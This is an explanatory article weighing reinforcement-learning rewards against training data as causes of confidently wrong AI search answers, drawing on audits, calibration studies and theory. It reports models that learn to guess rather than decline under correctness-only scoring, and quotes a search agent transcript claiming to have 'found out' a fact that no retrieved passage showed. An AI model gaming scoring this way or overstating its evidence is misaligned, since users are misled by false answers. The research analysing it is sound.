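# Why AI search gives confidently wrong answers: reinforcement learning or training data?

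## How an AI search answer is made, and the two explanations of its errors

An AI search system combines a language model with a search engine. The model turns a user's question into one or more queries, the search engine returns pages or passages, and the model writes an answer. Many answers are right, but some are false, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. A *confidently wrong answer* is a false answer that the system gives without hedging, or with high stated or measured confidence, when it could have expressed doubt or declined to answer. Researchers often call such answers "hallucinations", a looser term for any plausible falsehood that a model produces.

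Researchers have offered two main explanations for confidently wrong answers. The *reward explanation* attributes them to reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score counts right answers and gives nothing for admitting ignorance, the model learns to guess. The *data explanation* attributes them to which facts, questions and expressions of doubt the training examples contain, and how often. Both could be true, and much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "training" and "confident".

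### One question, from query to answer

In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained a *search agent*, a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and decides when to answer. They instructed the model to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. A separate program runs each query the model writes and pastes the *retrieved text* (the passages the search returns) into the model's working text. The cycle repeats until the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, still bases its search chapter on this loop.

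In one of the published transcripts, the agent had to name the director of a film, given only that its cast included Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television western *Bonanza*. The correct answer is Louis King. The agent's first query returned a page on Ray Teal, who played Coffee. It then searched for a film with Cochran and Teal and got a biography of Cochran. The printed extract lists several films but does not mention Teal. The agent repeated the query and got the same page. Its next query included the name of the director Sam Peckinpah, which had not appeared in any of the printed passages, and returned a page about him whose extract mentions neither actor. The agent then wrote that it had "found out" that Peckinpah directed both men in *The Wild Bunch*, and it answered "Sam Peckinpah".

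In this run the search missed the evidence and the model filled the gap, but confident errors can also arise in other ways. Sometimes the model lacks the fact. When Jin and colleagues asked a version without a search engine for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, it named Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, and correctly answered McComb, Mississippi. The retrieved text may also be false, so that an answer faithful to it is still wrong. Or the model may have a usable signal of doubt, such as a low probability on its own answer, that its wording doesn't reflect. This may have happened in the Cochran transcript. The agent wrote twice that it still had to find the film, and its final sentence doesn't mention the difficulty, but the text doesn't show how probable "Peckinpah" was compared with other names.

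The instructions also matter, because they mention searching and answering but give no option to decline. An agent may therefore fail to say "I don't know" partly because nobody told it that it could, which is a fault of the prompt, not of the reward or training data.

Retrieved text is not training data, even for an agent that searches while it trains. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the calculation that updates the model, so it learned only from text it had generated. When they included the passages, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model over seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

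### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in a passage, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models with fully public training data, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, drawn from sources such as crawled web text and academic papers. A false sentence in this text counts as much as a true one, because the model is trained only to predict the text. The result is a *base model*. The Olmo 3 base models had also seen some of the kind of material used in later training, because the Olmo team followed pretraining with a round of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

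*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the same next-token objective with different examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model saw in training, describes these examples as prompt-response pairs. The collection for the earlier OLMo 2 holds 939,344 prompts. A model learns from such pairs what an answer looks like and whether a response to a hard question is ever "I don't know". If the example responses always give an answer, a model that imitates them well will always give one too.

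In RL from human preferences, a model learns from scores on its answers instead of imitating examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turning the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses, which were used for SFT on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, and RL adjusted it to raise the reward model's score. This stage optimises predicted human approval, which may or may not coincide with truth. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that trains directly on the preferred and rejected outputs, without a reward model.

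RL with a *correctness-only reward* uses a rule in place of human approval. The training examples are questions with an answer key, and the model supplies its own attempts. In Search-R1, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as described in *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on search agents that admit ignorance. If eight attempts produce one right answer, four wrong ones and three refusals, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer then scores +2.65, and the other seven attempts score −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages refusals as strongly as false answers,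 and it reinforces the right answer even if it was a lucky guess. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the mean is zero, so the reward has no effect on the model, whatever the mix of wrong answers and refusals.

Not all real systems require an exact match. The agent in *What Broke & Why* earns partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the answer key, which further encourages it to attempt an answer. The system card for OpenAI's *deep research*, a commercial search agent, describes RL on browsing tasks, with another model grading some responses against known answers and others against written rubrics. Unlike an exact-match rule, a rubric can give credit for admitting a gap in the evidence.

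The order of the stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what each stage changes inside open models, lists SFT, DPO and then RL for OLMo 2, but SFT, RL, DPO and then a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5. One line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL. A comparison "before and after RL" can therefore mean different things in different model families.

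### Three measures of confidence

*Token confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Most answers span several tokens, so researchers have to combine the tokens' probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36, while the geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.6. *Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Willingness to abstain* is shown by whether the model answers or declines when given the option.

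These measures overlap only modestly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 between stated confidence and an adjusted form of token confidence, and each helped to predict abstention partly independently of the other.

One reason is that token confidence is the probability of a particular string of words in a particular place. "Louis King" and "the director was Louis King" make the same claim with different probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to encourage abstention, lists wording and length among the things that distort such scores. The preceding text also has a large effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt that preceded them when the probability was measured. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare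 question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed which was better calibrated, token confidence or stated confidence.

Stated confidence has a different weakness because it is also generated text and depends on how the model has learned to describe its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked for it.

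Whether a model abstains depends on both its confidence and its cut-off for answering, and two equally confident models can have different cut-offs. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only then were offered the choice between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". On one factual quiz, accuracy ranged from 54% to 65% across four models without extended reasoning, and abstention from 9% to 72%.

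Kumaran also compared how well token confidence and stated confidence predict whether an answer is right. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token confidence scored 0.62 to 0.80 and stated confidence 0.51 to 0.68. Stated confidence was considerably better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer than whether the answer was right. In one extreme case, a model stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of the questions. The questions in this part of the study were multiple choice, so each answer was a single letter and differences in wording did not matter. Token confidence may do less well on the free-text answers of a search system.

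A training experiment with one measure tests only one version of the claim about what causes confident errors. Rewarding a model only for correct answers directly affects how often it abstains. If its stated confidence also rises, that needs a further explanation.

### Calibration, accuracy and precision

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow the comparison with a weather forecaster: over all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

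| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. The ten wrong answers in the top row are the confidently wrong ones. Perfect calibration would not eliminate such answers, because one in twenty answers given at 95% confidence should still be wrong. The ECE also does not show the direction of the error, since the bottom row adds to the total even though it is underconfident. A system that attached 69% confidence to every one of these answers would have an ECE of zero, because 69 of the 100 are right, but its confidence scores would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

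Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten such groups to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions on a multiple-choice exam. For the small model Qwen3 4B, the ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.04 before post-training (all training after the base model) to 0.24 after it, while accuracy rose by about two points. All six models they tested moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that something in post-training damages calibration. It doesn't show which stage is responsible, because the study compares only the base model and the finished product, and both the objective and the examples change in between. The choice of measure also matters here. For one fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B in its chat format, the ECE was 0.11 when the researchers read the probability the model gave to "true", and 0.41 when they asked it for a percentage.

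When a system may decline to answer, its *accuracy* (the share of all questions that it answers correctly) can differ from its *precision* (the share of its attempted answers that are correct). Liu and colleagues gave 80 questions to a 7-billion-parameter model and to a version that another team had trained by RL to give correct search answers. Both were told to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. Their percentages imply that the original model got 33 right and 32 wrong and declined 15 times, while the RL version got 41 right and 36 wrong and declined 3 times. Accuracy, the usual measure, rose from 41% to 51%, but precision rose only from 51% to 53%, and the RL version gave four more wrong answers. With 80 questions, a difference of four could easily be chance, but the fall from 15 refusals to 3 is less likely to be.

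### What the two explanations say

The reward explanation predicts that fall in refusals. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while a refusal scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing always has the higher expected score under such grading, and this holds even when a search has failed. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to search agents, saying that rewards for correctness encourage long searches and discourage any admission of uncertainty. A variant of the explanation concerns training on human preferences, which, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

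If this explanation is right, refusals should become rarer specifically during the RL stage. Changing the score, for instance by deducting points for wrong answers, should bring them back even if the questions stay the same. Some models should also answer despite a measurable signal of doubt. The explanation accounts well for the loss of refusals but less well for an assured tone, because an exact-match rule checks only the final answer, so a hedge outside the answer field doesn't affect the score.

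The data explanation attributes confident errors to gaps in what the model was trained on. The model learns little about a fact that occurs once in trillions of tokens, and people seldom publish pages saying that they don't know something, such as where a minor singer grew up. If the later training examples contain few unanswerable questions (questions with a false premise, missing information or an unknown answer) and few responses that decline, the model has few examples from which to learn when to decline. This explanation predicts that confident errors appear before any RL. They should be most common for rare facts and unfamiliar kinds of question, and they should become less common when developers add facts or examples of declining without changing the training objective.

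Some observations fit both explanations equally well. For example, errors that cluster on rare facts could come from sparse training data, but rare facts are also where a model is least sure and where a reward for guessing would have the most effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* combines the two explanations, treating flaws in the data as one source of a baseline error rate that training incentives then amplify. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots, reviews another explanation, that no language model can be correct on every possible input. That may well be true, but it does not explain why a system answers when it could decline.

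Two things complicate the division between reward and data. First, next-token prediction is a training objective but not reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that pretraining and SFT fit the model to a fixed outside dataset, while RL trains it on its own outputs. Kalai and colleagues argue that the pretraining objective would produce errors even from error-free text. This does not support the reward explanation, because no reward is involved, and it only partly fits the data explanation, because cleaner text would not remove the errors. Second, their argument about guessing is mainly about benchmarks, which affect a model only to the extent that developers train or select models for good scores.

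The other complication is that RL also depends on data, in the form of questions, preference labels and answer keys. Ouyang and colleagues noticed two opposite faults in InstructGPT. It hedged too much on simple questions, which they suspected was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. It also went along with false premises, offering theories on why one should eat socks after meditating, which they attributed to the small number of such prompts in the training set. If they are right, the examples explain why the same training process made the model too doubtful on some questions and not doubtful enough on others. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of the answer key. When the Search-R1 agent had to name the rock band Weezer's debut album, it found a page that described the album as self-titled and answered "Weezer". Jin and colleagues list the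 run as a failure because the key said "The Blue Album". In training, a key like that would give a true answer a reward of zero, the same as a false one.

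## What audits of deployed AI search systems show

In an audit, researchers question a finished product as a user would, then compare its answers with known facts or with the pages it cites. This shows how often users get wrong answers, and sometimes how often the product declines to answer. It is much weaker evidence about the causes, because auditors can't see how the company trained its model, what the search returned or what instructions the company added.

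### Identifying news articles

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. It published the results the next month in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, chose an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

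Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers also looked for hedges, such as "it appears", and for admissions that a tool could not find the article, so this audit comes closest to counting confidently wrong answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts and never declined to answer. It signalled doubt in only 15 responses, so at least 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) carried no warning. Microsoft's Copilot was the only one of the eight tools that declined more questions than it answered.

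Many publishers block the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) of some AI companies, so in some of the failures the tool may have had no access to the article. That would explain why it could not find the correct answer, but not why it answered anyway. Google's Gemini gave only one completely correct response, even though half of the publishers allowed its crawler.

CJR ran each query once, and few people use AI search to trace an excerpt to its source, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how often these tools are wrong on ordinary questions. The finding about refusals is more informative. Every tool except Copilot was more likely to answer wrongly than to decline to answer.

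### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real search queries. Journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had produced them.

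In the most quoted result, 45% of responses had at least one significant problem, counting missing context and poor sourcing as well as inaccuracy. Significant problems with accuracy, including inaccurate quotations, appeared in 20% of responses, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. The assistants differed much more on sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's responses had a significant problem, compared with 15% to 24% for the others.

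The systems refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions on local topics. The EBU did not count hedges, but it gives examples of unwarranted confidence. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

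The examples also show how hard it is to tell from a wrong answer what caused it. Asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis, and in the same response gave the date of his death in April. Training data from before April could explain the name, but the system evidently also had the newer fact and failed to conclude that Francis was no longer Pope. The search was clearly at fault in another case, when Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

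The BBC could compare its results with those of a similar test it ran in December 2024. Refusals fell from 13 to 1, and the share of responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU cites the drop in refusals alongside figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later. It linked this change to the addition of live web search and to a rise in false answers, but the BBC comparison doesn't show such a rise. The EBU also cites the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and evaluation reward guessing. Either explanation may be right, but this kind of audit can't test them because the companies changed both their models and their search functions in the same period.

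### Google's AI Overviews: accuracy

Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by a version of its Gemini model, above its ordinary search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The searches used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the *Miami Herald*'s reprint of the resulting *Times* article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

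The wrong answers in the article arose in different ways. One user asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a headline about it. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system found the right website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987 instead of 1986, and one of its sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. The Yo-Yo Ma error looks like a failure to read the retrieved text, whereas the Marley error may have come from the text itself.

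Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. These wrong answers probably make little difference. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA result on Google's corrected version of the test. Errors in the answer key also can't easily explain an improvement between two rounds that used the same key. The second objection is stronger. Difficult trivia questions are a reasonable way to compare two versions of a product, but they don't measure the error rate for everyday searches.

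The article nevertheless applies the error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries. At that rate, an estimate of 57 million wrong answers an hour would fall to about 8 million, even if everyday questions were as hard as SimpleQA's. This correction is rough because trending queries are not a random sample of searches.

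Oumi did not record whether the wrong overviews contained hedges, so its figures measure how often the answers are false and set only an upper limit on how often they are confidently false.

### Google's AI Overviews: support from the cited pages

Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported each overview. Press accounts put the share of answers without full support at either 51% or 56%, and Webb shows that these figures come from two samples. For February 2026, Oumi had usable citations for 1,609 overviews, and 52% of them were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. The 51% is probably a version of this figure. The 56% comes from a smaller sample of 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds, and it was up from 37% in the first round.

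The *Times* described the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. Sims described them as shares of searches in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, which is closer to correct, because Oumi calculated them from all 158 overviews. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The larger sample gives a better estimate of the February level, but only the 158-question sample shows the change. The 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample that small, although questions with usable citations in both rounds may not be typical.

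Oumi classed an overview as unsupported if a single claim in it lacked support, even if everything in it was true. It also compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and Gemini may have used other parts of the pages.

The widely reported figure of about one unsupported claim in nine comes from Xu and colleagues. They collected 7,583 overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026, used a language model to split them into single factual claims, and had the same model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support:

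- 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed.

Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The main weakness is that the researchers did not collect cited pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also a problem because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

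*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse result for health questions. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of realistic health conversations. They checked the statements in the AI overviews with HallOumi, a public model from Oumi related to the one in the *Times* study. HallOumi rated only 47% of the statements with a readable citation as supported. It was stricter than the human reviewers who checked 100 of its verdicts, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. In one example, an overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

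| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Claims or statements checked | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | 4,876 | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 98,020 | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | 12,175 | 47% (57% corrected) |

Topic does not explain the gap between the last two rows, because 95% of claims had support in the 74 health overviews from the study of trending searches. The HealthBench questions were much longer, averaging 44 words, and the two teams used different checking models and units of text. These rates are best compared within a single study.

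Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with criteria that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made one. Support from the cited pages was unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.01, and overviews without citations did about as well as the rest. This may be because Gemini answers largely from what it learned in training, or because the system writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. The results are consistent with both explanations. In either case, counting unsupported claims is a poor way to estimate how many claims are false.

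### Tests with search switched off

Developers publish the results of their own factuality tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many of these tests are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine. They can therefore show the model's tendency to guess separately from search errors.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers several such tests. On a set of hard questions written by people, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, so almost a third of the answers it attempted were false. Anthropic's main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing raises a model's score only if more than half of its guesses are right.

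High accuracy and readiness to decline don't always go together. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, an independent test of factual recall, but came only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off on closed-book questions, where Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 would have scored higher if only right answers counted, but its net score was slightly lower. If Anthropic calculated this score as it did for Mythos Preview, the additional answers were wrong at least as often as they were right.

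Google's own test found that Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, according to the *Times* article in the Miami Herald, whereas Oumi found errors in 9% of AI Overviews that used Gemini 3. Google agrees that the overviews are more accurate than the model alone. However, the 19-point difference does not reliably measure how much search contributes, because AI Overviews run on a customised version of Gemini and the two tests may not have used the same questions.

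### Do paid models guess more because of reinforcement learning?

CJR found that Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, which cost $20 and $40 a month, gave more correct answers than the free Perplexity and Grok 2. They also gave more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. This pattern resembles the fall in refusals after RL that Liu and colleagues found. The paid models may have received more RL, which taught them to guess, but the resemblance doesn't establish this.

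However, the audit contains no information on how much RL any of these models received. It also covers only two pairs of products, and the products in each pair may differ in several ways at once. A subscription may provide a larger model trained on more text, a search that reads more pages, or instructions that put more emphasis on answering directly, and any of these could reduce refusals.

A wider search alone could make the paid version of a tool give both more right answers and more wrong ones than the free version. Suppose that both versions use the same model, which answers whenever its search returns an article resembling the excerpt. Out of 200 excerpts, the free version finds such an article for 100, and it is the right article in 60 cases. The paid version searches more widely and finds one for 160 excerpts, of which 80 are right. The paid version then gives 20 more right answers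 and 40 more wrong ones, and declines 60 fewer questions, even though both versions had the same training.

Company policy can also cause refusals. When an excerpt seemed to concern politics, Gemini often declined with a stock message that it could not currently help with elections and political figures, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first BBC test. If Google relaxed such a rule, refusals would fall without any change in how the model handles uncertainty.

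The BBC's results give no sign that paid products decline to answer less often than free ones. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro in the first round and the free versions in the second. If the paid versions declined less often, refusals should have increased in the second round, but the three products produced at most one refusal in the first round and one in the second. This is a weak test because refusals were so rare in both rounds and the products changed between them.

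Copilot declined most of CJR's excerpts in February 2025, but it almost never declined the BBC's news questions in tests a few months before and after. The tasks differed, and the versions of Copilot may have too, so a refusal rate on one task is weak evidence of how a company trained the model.

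## What theory predicts about guessing and rare facts

Theorists start with the training objective and work out which errors it should produce, whereas auditors see only the finished product. The main theoretical argument comes from Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. It shows that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and that common ways of scoring answers make guessing a better strategy than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds new experiments.

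### Judging answers and generating them

The pretraining half compares two tasks: generating a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the items in their judging test come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

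*generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ*

The term |V|/|E| is small when false answers greatly outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof treats the two ways to fail the test separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will generate the statement at least that often. Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text. A model that matches the text must then place about 30% of its own output below the 1/|E| cut-off. Valid statements can make up very little of this output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid text makes up half of the test.

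Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday that never came up in training, and that real text on the subject always gives the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Its misclassification rate is 0.5, and δ is zero because nothing lies above the cut-off. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

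A model that always answers "I don't know" does just as badly on the judging test, but it makes no errors. The theorem allows for this through δ, which is 1 here because all of the model's output lies above the cut-off and none of the real text does. This brings the guaranteed minimum below zero.

Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Here, δ measures one respect in which a model's output resembles its training text, so an honest refusal can count as miscalibration. The theorem gives no reason to think that accurate confidence scores cause errors.

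Pretraining should make δ small. The loss for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose statements above the cut-off make up 60% of the text but only 50% of the model's output. Raising their probabilities by a common factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss in this direction is exactly δ, here 0.1. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training should bring δ close to zero.

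### Facts that appear once

This result becomes a prediction about training data when the facts follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already made that connection in a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first released in 2023. They distinguished systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from arbitrary ones, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn a rule for comparing numbers, but it can't learn what one person ate from any amount of text about other people's lunches.

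Kalai and Vempala estimated how many arbitrary facts a model has never seen by using a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates the share of future facts that are missing from it. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's error rate must be at least about as high as this share. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of the model's statements about lunches should be false.

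Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions, and to training text that sometimes declines to answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

*error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their own illustration is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the size of the training set. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 20 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 19%. With a million examples the third term grows to 12 points, and the guarantee falls to about 8%.

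The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple learner that comes very close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in its training data and picks a date at random for everyone else. All its errors therefore concern people it never saw, and the facts it saw once matter only because they indicate how many such people there are. The 20% applies to questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so it isn't a forecast for the questions users ask.

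Adding refusals to the pretraining text has limited benefit, because people decline to answer when they themselves don't know, which is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know. If half of all text about each person's birthday said that the date was unknown, the same learner would decline half the time, whether or not it had memorised the birthday. It would make fewer errors, but only because it answered fewer questions.

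Rare facts also explain only some of the errors. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors were not statistically inevitable and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. Models also make mistakes when counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing facts can't explain the difference.

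### When a guess pays

The second half of the argument needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty λ. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero, and so better than declining, only if

*p > λ/(1 + λ)*

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Expected score at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 |
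|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worth making if it has any chance of being right. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) Instead of deducting λ points for a wrong answer, a developer can get the same effect by scoring it zero and giving λ/(1 + λ) points for a refusal. A penalty of 3, for instance, becomes 0.75 points for a refusal.

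A comparison from OpenAI shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini in the announcement of their 2025 paper. The *Nature* paper reports a second run of both models, with somewhat different percentages. The last two columns below show rescored results for both sets, in points per 100 questions.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
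|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy both times. In the 2025 figures it leads by two points but gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. But the GPT-5 model wasn't very cautious either. Fewer than half of its answers were right, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

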